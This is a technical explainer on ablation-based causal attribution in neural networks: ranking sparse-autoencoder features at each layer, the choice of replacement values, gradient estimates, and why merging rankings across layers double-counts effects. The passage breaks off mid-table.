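# Layer-by-layer causal attribution in deep networks: ranking features by ablation at each layer and combining the rankings

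## Layers, features and what an ablation sweep produces

Layer-by-layer causal attribution is a method for finding which internal parts of a neural network cause a particular behaviour. A researcher removes one part, runs the network again and measures how much the output changes. Repeating this for many parts of one layer gives a ranking of those parts. The researcher can do the same at other layers, and may then want to merge the rankings into one list for the whole network. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained network computes what it does by studying its components.

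### Layers and the residual stream

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. At the end, the network converts the last vector into one number, called a logit, for every item in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token.

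Neither part of a layer overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds to it. If x is the vector at some position when it enters a layer, the vector that leaves is

x + attention(x) + MLP(x + attention(x))

where the attention part also draws on the vectors at other positions, and where some rescaling steps are left out for simplicity. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel. It does no processing itself. At any depth it equals the token's original vector plus everything that earlier layers have added, and an addition stays in place unless a later layer removes it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do just that, by reading a direction and writing its negative.

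### From neurons to features

The obvious units to remove are neurons, the individual activations inside an MLP, but many of them are hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes one neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations, with the directions nearly at right angles. Each neuron then contributes to many directions, so removing it disturbs several unrelated concepts at once.

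Researchers therefore prefer to remove features, meaning directions in a layer's activations that they treat as single units. The standard tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. An early and influential example is Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity*, which decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. Written out, the decomposition is

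x = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b + e

Each d is a fixed direction that the SAE learned in training. Each a is the strength of the corresponding feature on the current input, and is never negative and usually zero. The term b is a constant. The last term, e, is the SAE error, the part of the vector that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Training reduces this error while either penalising the use of many features at once or keeping only the k strongest features active (a "TopK" SAE).

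The error can be small. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) trained an SAE on a late layer of GPT-2 small, and the SAE explained 99.7% of the variance in the activations. But Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey of the field, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, that small errors may still accumulate through later layers.

Researchers normally train a separate SAE for each layer, so feature 100 at layer 5 has no connection with feature 100 at layer 6. Until recently, few models had SAEs at every layer. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides them for all layers of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with dictionaries of about 16,000 features or more. With collections like this, researchers can sweep a whole network without first training dozens of autoencoders.

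### Ablation, metric and score

Ablating a feature means replacing its activation during a run, most simply with zero, though an average or the value from another input can also be used. The researcher sets one feature's activation to zero, rebuilds the vector, and runs the rest of the network from there.

There are two ways to rebuild the vector without the feature. The first subtracts the feature's term from the original vector, which changes only the feature and leaves the SAE error in place. The second uses the autoencoder's reconstruction minus that term, which removes both the feature and the error. The fair baseline for the second method is a run that uses the full reconstruction, because a comparison with the untouched network would also attribute the effect of the missing error to the feature.

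Measuring the effect also requires a metric, a single number read from the output. Munigety prompts GPT-2 small with sentences of the form "When [name] and [other name] went to the [place]…", in which one of the two people then gives an object to someone, and the model has to supply the other person's name. The metric is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, and it averages 3.73 in clean runs. Removing one feature that responds to a particular name lowers it by about 0.7 on prompts where that name is the answer.

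A feature's score is the clean metric minus the metric after ablation. A positive score means the feature supports the behaviour, and a negative score means it works against it. Papers differ on the sign, and Zhang and colleagues define the effect as ablated minus clean, so a supporting feature is negative in their notation. When the natural measurement is an error, the metric is the error with its sign reversed, so the score is the rise in error after ablation.

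### The sweep

With these pieces the procedure is short:

1. Choose a behaviour, a set of inputs that show it, and a metric.
2. Run the network untouched and record the clean metric.
3. At one layer, ablate one feature, finish the run, and subtract the new metric from the clean one. Average over the inputs.
4. Put the feature back, do the same for the next one, and sort the layer's features by score.
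5. Move to another layer and start again at step 3.

Every ablation begins from the intact network, so each score describes the loss of one feature with all the others available.

A full sweep takes a lot of computation. Zhang and colleagues point out that each intervention usually needs its own run of the network, so 16,000 features at each of 26 layers would require more than 400,000 runs for every input. Researchers can skip inactive features, because setting them to zero changes nothing, but they still mostly test a selection.

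*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests one of the larger selections of features. Each feature responds to a single vocabulary item, such as one noun or one digit, and the metric is the logit of that item. The tests cover 208 layers across seven pairings of a language model with a family of SAEs. In 178 of these layers, removing such a feature lowered the logit by a statistically significant amount. The average score is 0.52 for numbers and digits, 0.22 for function words and 0.06 for content nouns. In one check on 2,872 features from a single SAE family, 88.3% had a positive score.

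### A sweep of a forecasting model

In *Dissecting Chronos*, Mishra (2026) ran an ablation sweep on Chronos-T5-Large, a transformer with 710 million parameters that forecasts time series. The sweep shows both why the method is appealing and why its numbers need careful reading. The model scales each past value and assigns it to one of 4,096 bins, which it uses in place of words. A 24-layer encoder processes the past values, and a 24-layer decoder produces the forecast (Mishra calls the layers blocks).

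Mishra trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 features each at six points in the network and ran ablations at three of them (encoder blocks 5, 11 and 23). The test data came from ETT, a standard forecasting benchmark. Mishra measured error with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which applies to forecasts given as probability distributions and is zero for a perfect forecast. A feature's score is the rise in CRPS when it is ablated. Mishra ran 392 single-feature ablations, 64 at each block and another 200 at block 23 in a separate run with more data.

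| Encoder block | Features ablated | Mean score | Median score | Largest score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 64 | 3.05 | 0.95 | 26.32 |
| 11 | 64 | 5.15 | 1.26 | 38.61 |
| 23 | 64 | 3.73 | 2.98 | 11.65 |
| 23 (larger run) | 200 | 2.37 | 2.37 | 2.44 |

Every one of the 392 ablations made the forecast worse. Feature 4616 at block 11 has the largest score, and a few features at blocks 5 and 11 score far above the rest. Mishra concludes that the causally critical features are in the middle of the encoder, and that many of them detect sudden changes in the series. The last encoder block has far more features with a recognisable meaning (59.8% received a label, against 25.8% at block 11), but its individual features matter less.

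I would expect some of the 392 removals to help or do nothing, and the larger run suggests why none did.

Its 200 scores are almost identical, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The SAE error is probably the cause. The procedure Mishra describes sets the feature to zero, decodes, and puts the result back into the network without restoring the error, then compares the new forecast with the original. If the error is the cause, every score includes the same fixed contribution from replacing the real activation with its reconstruction, and is positive whether or not the feature matters.

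A second test fits this reading. Mishra also removed features cumulatively, and at block 23 the CRPS went from 3.59 to 3.58 as the number of removed features rose to 200. A fixed rise in CRPS that appears with the first removal would produce this flat line. In the smaller run, the CRPS fell from 3.62 to 2.73 over 64 features. Mishra suggests that some features at this block serve other kinds of data and interfere on ETT.

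The smaller runs are also noisy. With 256 stretches of data and 4 sampled forecasts for each, scores at block 23 reached 11.65, but with 1,024 stretches and 8 samples, none exceeded 2.44. Blocks 5 and 11 had only the smaller runs, whose results Mishra describes as statistically limited. The effect at block 11 is real, since removing 64 features there raised the CRPS from 2.61 to 25.32, far more than a fixed added error could explain. The exact rank of feature 4616 is less certain, because removing it alone supposedly added 38.61 to the error, more than the total error with 64 features removed.

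The sweep is also limited to 64 features at each block, under 1% of the dictionary, which Mishra picked by the length of their direction vectors before any causal test. Feature 4616 ranks first among those 64, but one of the block's other 8,128 features could score higher. *Universal Redundancies in Time Series Foundation Models*, a 2026 ICML paper, reports redundant components in the intermediate layers of leading forecasting models, which is in some tension with these results.

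### From several lists to one

The statement that block 11 holds the most critical features already compares scores across layers. Other researchers go further and print a merged ranking, one ordered list with entries from many layers. Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, did so for Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 28 layers that they had adapted to forecasting by training only its input and output stages. Their units are larger than features: 448 attention heads (the parallel subunits of the attention part) and 28 MLPs. They set the output of each to zero in turn and recorded the rise in the model's loss, its training error, on periodic series such as sine waves. As a control they did the same on series without a period. These are the eight highest scores of the 476:

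| Component | Layer | Score, periodic series | Score, control series |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MLP | 1 | 5.75 | 2.31 |
| Head 4 | 1 | 4.50 | 0.69 |
| Head 0 | 20 | 3.40 | 0.13 |
| Head 6 | 13 | 3.35 | 2.56 |
| Head 6 | 23 | 2.00 | 0.06 |
| Head 8 | 21 | 1.85 | −0.25 |
| Head 3 | 15 | 1.55 | 0.38 |
| Head 8 | 11 | 1.25 | 0.56 |

The heads' order depends on the metric. Head 6 of layer 13 ranks fourth for periodic series, but it matters nearly as much for the controls. It drops to seventh of these eight heads when they are ranked by the difference between the two columns, which Roger and colleagues call selectivity.

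Readers naturally take a list like this to show the parts of the network that produce the behaviour, most important first. For features, the argument for this reading has four premises.

1. A score measures what a feature contributes to the metric in the intact network.
2. Scores from different layers are in a common unit, so a score of 3 at layer 1 and a score of 3 at layer 20 stand for the same amount.
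3. Features at different layers are different things.
4. Contributions add, so the effect of removing several features is the sum of their scores.

The conclusion is that one sorted list shows the causes of the behaviour across the whole network.

The argument is attractive because the scores at every layer measure changes in the same output number and the residual stream is a sum of what the layers have written, but it depends on four premises that a sweep does not guarantee. Sorting features from several layers by importance requires that the scores share a unit and that they describe the intact network. Counting ten entries as ten separate causes requires that no feature appears twice under different names. Saying that those ten account for half of the behaviour requires that their contributions add.

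## Ranking the features of one layer

A merged list can be no better than the single-layer rankings it combines, and even a single layer has no unique ranking. A feature's score depends on the inputs, the metric, the token positions, the value that replaces the activation, and how the SAE error is handled. Changing any of these can reorder the layer's features.

Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, show that a feature's rank can depend heavily on the inputs. They ranked all 32,768 features of the SAE for layer 4 of Pythia-70M, a small language model, by estimated score. Earlier researchers had linked 56 of these features to subject-verb agreement. On sentences that test agreement, 55 of the 56 ranked in the top 5%, but on general text only about 4% of the 56 did.

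A feature's score also depends on the metric. In the task with two names, a feature that raises both names' logits equally has a positive score if the metric is the right name's logit alone, but zero if the metric is the difference between the two logits.

Researchers also have to decide how to combine effects at different token positions. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) treat the same feature at two positions as two separate units when all prompts follow one template. For free text, they sum a feature's effects over all positions and then average over inputs, so a feature that helps at one word and hurts at another can score near zero. Sarkar and Deka average absolute values instead, which would rank a feature with strong but opposite effects high.

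### Choosing the replacement value

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compare the main options:

- Zero ablation sets the activation to zero.
- Mean ablation sets it to its average over the task's inputs.
- Resample ablation uses its value on another input, drawn at random from the task.
- Counterfactual ablation uses its value on a matched input that lacks the relevant information, such as the same sentence with different names.
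- Optimal ablation uses the one constant that keeps the model's output closest to the original.

These options measure different things. Suppose a feature has an activation of 5 on every prompt of a task. Zero ablation measures the effect of the feature's presence, and removing it may do a lot of damage. Mean ablation measures only the effect of variation in its activation. It replaces 5 with 5, so the score is exactly zero.

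Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement does damage. Deletion removes information about the input. Spoofing inserts false information, so later layers receive a value that points to a different input, or a combination of values that never occurred in training. A researcher who wants to know what a feature contributes is interested only in deletion.

Optimal ablation reduces spoofing as far as any replacement that ignores the input can. Any such replacement, even a random one, amounts to a mixture of constants, and a mixture does, on average, at least as much damage as the best constant in it. Zero ablation and optimal ablation both delete all the information about the input, so if zero ablation gives a larger score, the excess must be spoofing.

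However, the best constant has no formula, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, does the same with up to 1,000 training steps per component, which would take a lot of compute for a dictionary of 16,000 features.

Li and Janson scored the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small on the task with two names, with the rise in loss as the score:

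| Replacement | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Optimal-ablation score as a share of this method's score (median) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Resample | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 100% |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 88.9% |

By this account, nearly nine tenths of a typical zero-ablation score is spoofing. For a ranking, the correlations matter more than the sizes of the scores, and zero ablation does worst on the correlations too. Counterfactual ablation is a reasonable reference but not ground truth, because it lets some information about the input through. It also needs matched pairs of inputs, which aren't available for many behaviours. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that, because zero ablation is harsh, researchers have to keep more components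 in a circuit to preserve its performance.

A 2026 experiment on Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google with 26 layers, shows how far the disagreement can go. The experimenter trained an SAE on layer 12 and found a feature that responds to the second occurrence of a repeated word or phrase. To learn which attention head in that layer drives the feature, the experimenter ablated the heads one at a time, with the feature's own activation as the metric. These are the scores of four heads, as percentages of the clean activation:

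| Attention head | Score, zero ablation | Score, mean ablation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 57% | −7% |
| 0 | 19% | −4% |
| 6 | 12% | −1% |
| 2 | about 0% | −14% |

Under zero ablation, head 3 appears to drive the feature. Under mean ablation, none of these heads supports the feature, and head 2 has the largest effect, though it has almost none under zero ablation. The results probably differ because a head never outputs exactly zero in normal operation, so zero ablation gives later computations a vector unlike any they received in training. The experiment covered one layer and did not include resample ablation, but a claim that "head 3 drives this feature" would have depended entirely on the choice of zero. Ablating head 6 reduced another feature in the same SAE by about 30% under both methods, which is much better evidence that a head drives a feature.

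Zero is a less unusual value for an SAE feature than for a head, because most features are inactive on most inputs. This makes zero a sensible default for features, but removing a feature from a context where it is always active may still produce a vector unlike those the network normally produces. It is worth ranking a layer with at least two replacement values and treating features whose ranks differ sharply between them as unresolved.

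### Removing a feature and keeping the error

The forecasting sweep in the previous section probably went wrong because the SAE error disappeared along with each feature. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, use a procedure that avoids this:

1. Run the network up to the chosen layer and record the vector x.
2. Encode x with the SAE, decode the result, and store the difference between x and this reconstruction. The difference is the SAE error e.
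3. Set the feature's activation to zero and decode again.
4. Add e to the new reconstruction.
5. Put the sum back into the network at the same layer and position, and finish the run.

These steps amount to subtracting the feature's term aⱼdⱼ from x. For a replacement value r other than zero, the network continues from x − (aⱼ − r)dⱼ.

A simple check is to run all five steps without changing any feature. The result should be x and the score should be zero. If the score isn't zero, every score in the sweep contains something besides the effect of its feature.

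For a different measurement in the same work, Hoang and colleagues leave the error out of both runs. This also isolates the feature, but later layers then start from a slightly different vector, so the two procedures may give different scores.

### Matched random controls

A positive score does not show that a feature is specifically involved in the behaviour, because removing almost any active feature may disturb the network. A random sample from the whole dictionary is a poor baseline because most of the sampled features will be inactive. Removing inactive features changes nothing, so nearly any selection of active features would look important by comparison.

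Hoang and colleagues therefore match their controls to the features under test. They worked with layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, three kinds of SAE with about 65,000 features each, and four tasks that the model has to work out from its prompt:

- Copying: repeat the word that followed an earlier occurrence of a random pattern.
- Labelling: give the label that the prompt assigns to certain trigger words.
- Rules: complete a rule about invented categories.
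- Translation: translate a word in a format set by examples.

For each task they selected features that were active on at least 90% of the examples and consistently active across groups of prompts. This left 4 to 78 features for each pair of task and SAE. They removed all the features in each set at once, at the last position of the prompt, on examples that the intact model had answered correctly. They then did the same for 20 random sets of equal size, whose features fired about as often and as strongly.

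Each cell below gives the fall in accuracy in percentage points, first for the selected features and then for the average control, with the number of features removed in brackets:

| Task | ReLU SAE | TopK SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copying | 4.3 / 1.7 (5) | 34.9 / 4.3 (5) | 35.7 / 4.2 (4) |
| Labelling | 23.5 / 6.6 (25) | 81.6 / 6.4 (9) | 80.1 / 5.3 (14) |
| Rules | 28.7 / 5.6 (78) | 52.9 / 4.3 (22) | 82.1 / 7.9 (20) |
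| Translation | 10.1 / 1.3 (27) | 27.1 / 1.8 (14) | 34.0 / 2.5 (16) |

Removing the selected features does more damage than removing the controls in all 12 combinations, but the margin varies greatly. Removing five selected features of the ReLU SAE lowers copying accuracy by 4.3 points, while removing a matched random set lowers it by 1.7. The controls do some damage in every combination, and with a small enough margin for error, a researcher could mistake several of them for causal findings.

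Hoang and colleagues note that these results, which are for whole sets of features, do not show that each selected feature is necessary. A researcher can apply the same idea to single features by comparing each feature's score with the scores of other features that fire equally often and equally strongly. Features whose ablation does no more damage than ablating their matches can then be left out of the ranking.

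### The whole damage curve

Researchers often summarise a ranking by the damage from removing its top k features. The number depends on an arbitrary k and gives little idea of how the effect is spread. The Gemma-2-2B experiment with repeated phrases offers a fuller picture. The experimenter ranked the 16,384 features by how much more active they were on repeated tokens than on control sequences, removed the top ones together, and recorded the fall in accuracy from a baseline of about 58%:

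| Features removed | Fall in accuracy (points) | Fall per newly removed feature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 2.6 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 4.7 | 0.42 |
| 25 | 8.9 | 0.28 |
| 50 | 10.1 | 0.05 |

Ablating fifty random features lowered accuracy by less than one point, so the effect of ablating the top-ranked features is real. That effect is spread across many features. Ablating the top five causes about a quarter of the damage that ablating the top fifty does, so calling those five "the repetition features" would leave out most of it. The curve is nearly flat after 25 features, although accuracy is still far above zero. The remaining ability must depend on something this ranking missed, such as lower-ranked features, the SAE error or other layers.

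A curve can also show that a score is faulty when a top-k figure would miss it, as happened at the forecasting model's last encoder block, where the curve was flat.

### Rankings from different training runs

A feature's number identifies it only within one trained SAE. The experimenter retrained the Gemma-2-2B SAE twice from new random seeds, and the top-ranked features had different numbers each time. In all three runs, the top five included a feature described as responding to the second occurrence of a recent token. The damage from removing the top 50 features varied more, at 10.1, 18.8 and 12.2 points.

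Another researcher therefore can't replicate a finding such as "feature 15289 ranks first" as stated, but can test whether a feature with the same behaviour ranks near the top in a new SAE and whether the damage curve has a similar shape. With only one training run, researchers can't tell how much of the damage is due to the random seed.

Dictionary size also affects how many features score highly. Sarkar and Deka counted the features at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B whose estimated score passed a fixed threshold. The count was 328 in a dictionary of 16,384 features, fell to 171 at 65,536, and rose to 1,427 at about a million. They suggest that the dip comes from feature splitting, where a larger SAE divides one feature into two and each half falls below the threshold, but they tested this only indirectly. If they are right, an important direction can rank lower just because the dictionary is larger.

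### Estimating scores from gradients

Exact ablation needs a run for every feature. Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate from derivatives. It treats the metric M as a function of a component's activation a and asks what would happen if a changed to a′. Let δ = a′ − a. A Taylor expansion, which approximates a smooth function from its derivatives at one point, gives

M(a + δ) = M(a) + ∇M·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

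Here ∇M is the gradient, the rate at which the metric changes as the activation changes. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient itself changes. Attribution patching keeps only the first two terms. Since the score is M(a) − M(a + δ), the estimate is

score ≈ ∇M·(a − a′)

For an SAE feature set to zero, this estimate is the feature's activation times the derivative of the metric with respect to that activation. A single backward pass, as used in training, computes these derivatives for every feature at every layer.

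The estimate is exact if the metric is linear in the feature's activation, a. Suppose the metric is M(a) = 4a − a² and the activation is 2. Ablating the feature by setting a to 0 lowers the metric from 4 to 0, so the true score is 4. But attribution patching uses the slope at a = 2, which is 4 − 2·2 = 0, so it gives the feature a score of 0.

Integrated gradients deal with this by averaging the gradient at several points between the two activations:

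score ≈ (a − a′) · (1/N) Σ ∇M(a′ + (k/N)(a − a′)), for k = 0, 1, …, N − 1

In the example, ten points give an average slope of 2.2 and an estimated score of 4.4. The true score is 4, and using more points brings the estimate closer to it.

The costs differ widely. For 16,000 features at each of 26 layers, on one input:

| Method | Approximate cost |
| --- | --- |
| Exact ablation | 416,000 runs |
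| Attribution patching | two forward runs and one backward pass |
| Integrated gradients, ten points, one layer at a time | 260 gradient computations |
| Integrated gradients, ten points, one feature at a time | 4.16 million gradient computations |

The third row follows Marks and colleagues, who process together all units that do not depend on one another, so the compute required grows with the number of points and the depth of the network. The method in the fourth row isolates each feature properly but takes more compute than the exact ablations it would replace.

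A gradient estimate approximates the effect of one particular intervention. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, Sarkar and Deka compared gradient estimates with exact patching on 1,000 features and found a rank correlation of 0.84, rising above 0.95 among the top 5%. The correlation was only 0.36 with zero ablation and 0.19 with mean ablation. These low figures may be imprecise, because the p-value of 0.01 that Sarkar and Deka give for 0.36 would fit a sample of about 50 features. Even so, good agreement with one kind of ablation doesn't guarantee good agreement with another.

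### Errors that differ between layers

Gradient estimates are off by different proportions at different layers, which matters more in a sweep over many layers than a uniform proportional error would. Marks and colleagues found that attribution patching was accurate for most SAE features and errors in Pythia-70M, but underestimated effects in the first layer's MLP and the early residual stream. They switched to integrated gradients, which were much more accurate there.

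The estimate assumes that effects are linear, but an effect that starts in an early layer passes through more layers before it reaches the output, so it has more opportunity to become nonlinear. If a researcher ranks the estimated scores from all layers in one list, early features will rank too low, and the behaviour will seem to arise later in the network than it does. This error is present in the scores before they are merged, and it is separate from the real changes in score size with depth.

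Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, describe head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small, which detects repeated names. Its true effect in the task with two names is 0.765, which ranks it seventh among the model's 144 heads. Attribution patching estimates the effect at 0.174. This drops the head to 27th, so most circuits that a researcher drew from the ranking would omit it.

No standard adjustment for depth will fix this, because the pattern differs between models. Zhang and Wang measured how quickly the curvature of the metric changes as an activation moves toward its replacement. This rate governs the error that remains after a second-order correction. In GPT-2 small, it falls steadily from the first layer to the last. In Gemma-2-2B, it is roughly level, with occasional spikes at layers 3 and 7. In Pythia-410M, the least reliable estimates for the task with two names are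 in layers 11 to 15 of 24. A researcher therefore has to check the estimates against a sample of exact ablations at each layer of the model being studied.

### Correcting the estimates

AtP*, a 2024 refinement of attribution patching, changes how gradients pass through the attention mechanism and guards against contributions that cancel one another. In Zhang and Wang's tests on Pythia-410M, it lowered the error for attention heads from 4.4% to 2.9%. The error for MLP neurons fell only slightly, from 35.2% to 33.8%.

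Zhang and Wang argue that the error in the estimates comes mostly from how the rest of the network responds, and that earlier repairs were wrong to focus on the curvature of the component itself. In three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimates with local curvature alone made them far worse.

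Their own correction restores the second-order term of the Taylor expansion, so the estimate becomes

score ≈ −∇M·δ − ½ δᵀHδ

In the earlier example, the first term is 0 and the second is −½ · 4 · (−2) = 4, the true score. The full Hessian would be far too large to compute, but the formula uses only its product with δ. To get this product, the researcher computes the gradient, multiplies it by δ to get a single number, and differentiates that number.

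When the change in activation is large, one correction can overshoot. Zhang and Wang then divide the path from a to a′ into several steps and correct at each. The table gives the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
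| GPT-2 small, two names | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, two names | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual completion | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 |
| Pythia-410M, two names | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 |

The correction works very well in the first two cases but leaves most of the error in the third. In the fourth, a single step doubles the error. For the misplaced head in GPT-2 small, one step raises the estimate from 0.174 to 0.404 and the head's rank from 27th to 12th, which is still below its true rank.

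Zhang and Wang also tested SAE features, about 2,500 at each of layers 5 and 9 of GPT-2 small. The correction cut the average error by 81% to 86%. But plain attribution patching already had a correlation above 0.999 with the exact scores, so its ranking was nearly right. The test did not include the early layers, where Marks and colleagues found the estimates too low.

An exact ablation takes one forward run, so computing a separate correction for every component would be slower than measuring each effect directly. The correction saves time when one product serves many components, as Zhang and Wang describe. On Pythia-410M, it then takes 2.2 seconds per prompt, against 0.8 for attribution patching. But a product taken over all components at once also includes interactions between them, which an isolated ablation excludes. A sensible compromise is to correct only suspicious estimates, which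 Zhang and Wang identify by a second-order term that is large relative to the first. On GPT-2 small, this captured 97% of the improvement with 28% of the compute.

In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) ablate a small sample of a layer's components on one prompt to measure their exact effects. They find the median error of the attribution patching estimates for that sample and add it to the estimates they have not checked. They use the rest of their 256 measurements per layer on the components with the largest estimates. In Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to measure only the components with the largest estimates.

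The sample has to be representative. When Zhang, Zheng and Wang instead took the median error from the components with the largest estimates, the result was worse than applying no shift in eight of nine settings. Corrections learned on earlier prompts cut the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on factual completion, but raised it by 52% on the task with two names in Qwen2.5-7B.

Adding one constant to all of a layer's unchecked estimates keeps them in the same order, but it can change how that layer compares with the others, since each layer gets its own constant. The shared error that the method corrects therefore distorts a multi-layer ranking while leaving each single-layer ranking almost intact. Zhang, Zheng and Wang tested the method on attention heads and MLP neurons, but not on SAE features.

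## Total, direct and indirect effects

Comparing ablation scores across layers can be misleading even when every score is exact. Ablating a feature at an early layer also changes what later layers compute from it, so the score includes effects that pass through those layers. Causal inference, the study of how to measure cause and effect, has precise terms for separating a feature's direct effect from its effect through later layers.

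### Three effects of one change

The notation do(Z = z′) means that a researcher sets the variable Z to z′, regardless of the value its normal causes would have given it. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) defines total, direct and indirect effects for any system of causes. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) applies the same ideas to transformers. A network is an unusually easy case because the researcher can read and set any variable.

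Let Z be a feature with the clean value z, and let R stand for everything that later layers write, with the clean values r. When the researcher changes Z to z′, the later layers respond and write r′ instead. If M is the metric, the three effects are

total effect = M(clean) − M(do(Z = z′))

direct effect = M(clean) − M(do(Z = z′, R = r))

indirect effect = M(clean) − M(do(Z = z, R = r′))

The total effect lets the change spread through the whole network. The direct effect leaves open only the route from the feature straight to the output, because the researcher holds everything that later layers write at its clean value. For the indirect effect, the feature stays in place and the later layers write what they would have written without it. (Pearl and McGrath and colleagues subtract the other way round, so their signs are the opposite of these.)

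An ablation score is a total effect, because an ordinary sweep leaves the later layers free to respond.

Much of the literature on activation patching, which replaces an activation with its value on another input, calls a feature's total effect an indirect effect. Marks and colleagues do so in their work on sparse feature circuits. The label makes sense if the cause under study is the prompt and not the feature. Suppose a researcher wants to know why changing a name in the prompt changes the answer. The prompt's indirect effect through one feature is the change in the metric when the prompt stays the same and only that feature takes its value from the other prompt. This is the same run as an ablation of the feature, so one measurement gives both the feature's total effect and the prompt's indirect effect through it. McGrath and colleagues use the term in another way, giving all the later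 units their values from a different prompt. Because usage varies, it helps to check which activations the researchers replaced when a paper reports an indirect effect.

### A network with two layers

A small network shows how the three effects relate. Layer 1 writes a = 1 to the residual stream. Layer 2 reads a and writes b = a. The output is a + 2b = 3.

Suppose a researcher studies a at the point just after layer 1:

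| Run | a | b | Output | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 3 | |
| Ablate a and let b respond | 0 | 0 | 0 | total: 3 |
| Ablate a and hold b at its clean value | 0 | 1 | 2 | direct: 1 |
| Keep a and give b the value it would have without a | 1 | 0 | 1 | indirect: 2 |

Removing a costs 3, of which 1 is a's own contribution to the output and 2 goes through b.

The researcher then moves on to the point after layer 2. The stream now holds both b and the copy of a that layer 2 left in place. Ablating this copy comes too late to affect b, so the output falls only from 3 to 2. Ablating b lowers it from 3 to 1. The merged ranking is:

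| Rank | Feature | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | a, after layer 1 | 3 |
| 2 | b, after layer 2 | 2 |
| 3 | a, after layer 2 | 1 |

Each layer's scores add up to 3, which is the output. The merged list adds up to 6 because it counts the same 3 units of output twice, once at layer 1 and once at layer 2. Someone who read the merged scores as shares of the output would wrongly conclude that feature a at layer 1 produces half of it and the two features at layer 2 produce the other half.

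Leaving out the copy does not solve the problem. If the researcher scores only what each layer newly writes, a gets 3 and b gets 2, for a total of 5. Sweeps over attention heads and MLPs work this way, so they contain no copies but still count b's contribution under both b and a.

### Why every extra layer counts the output again

The pattern holds for any linear network. Suppose that everything after a certain layer is linear. The output is then

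w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + c

where each h is an activation in the layer, each w is the combined weight of all the routes from that activation to the output, and c is a constant. Setting h₁ to zero lowers the output by w₁h₁, and the same goes for the others. The layer's scores therefore add up to the output minus the constant. This requires the complete layer, with every feature, the SAE error and all token positions.

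The next layer's scores also add up to the output, apart from a different constant. A merged list from 26 complete layers would therefore count the output about 26 times, once per layer. In a linear network, contributions can be added within a single layer but not across layers.

*Deneb-Vritra* (2026) shows how large such sums can get. It measures how strongly a model prefers an answer option that carries a certain name over the option that fits a description, and this preference averages 7.5 logits. Mean-ablating any one of 21 attention heads changes the preference by more than one logit, so the sizes of these effects add up to over 21 logits, nearly three times the preference they are supposed to explain. Some of the effects may be negative, and nonlinear responses may also inflate the sum. But the layers with the largest effects include 11, 12 and 15, and if a head in layer 11 works through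 a head in layer 15, both scores include the same contribution. The twenty heads with the largest effects account for 44% of the summed positive effect over all heads, which doesn't mean that they account for 44% of the 7.5 logits.

### Nonlinear networks

In the two-layer example, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. Pearl shows that this is guaranteed only for linear systems. In his example, a patient takes aspirin if and only if he is being treated with a certain drug, and the drug works only in combination with aspirin. Assume also that aspirin alone does nothing. If a recovering patient stops the drug but continues the aspirin, the recovery ends, so the direct effect is one recovery. If he continues the drug but stops the aspirin, the recovery also ends, so the indirect effect is one recovery too. Stopping both ends the same recovery, so the total effect is one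 recovery, while the direct and indirect effects add up to two.

Pearl's general rule is that the total effect equals the indirect effect plus a direct effect measured after the later variables have changed. Once the patient has stopped taking aspirin, stopping the drug has no further effect, so adding the indirect effect of 1 to the direct effect of 0 gives the correct total of 1.

The same thing happens among features of one layer. In a nonlinear network, even a single layer's ablation scores may not add up to the output. Two small cases show that the sum can be off in either direction. In both, a = 1, b = 1 and the output is 1:

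| Rule for the output | Score of a | Score of b | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
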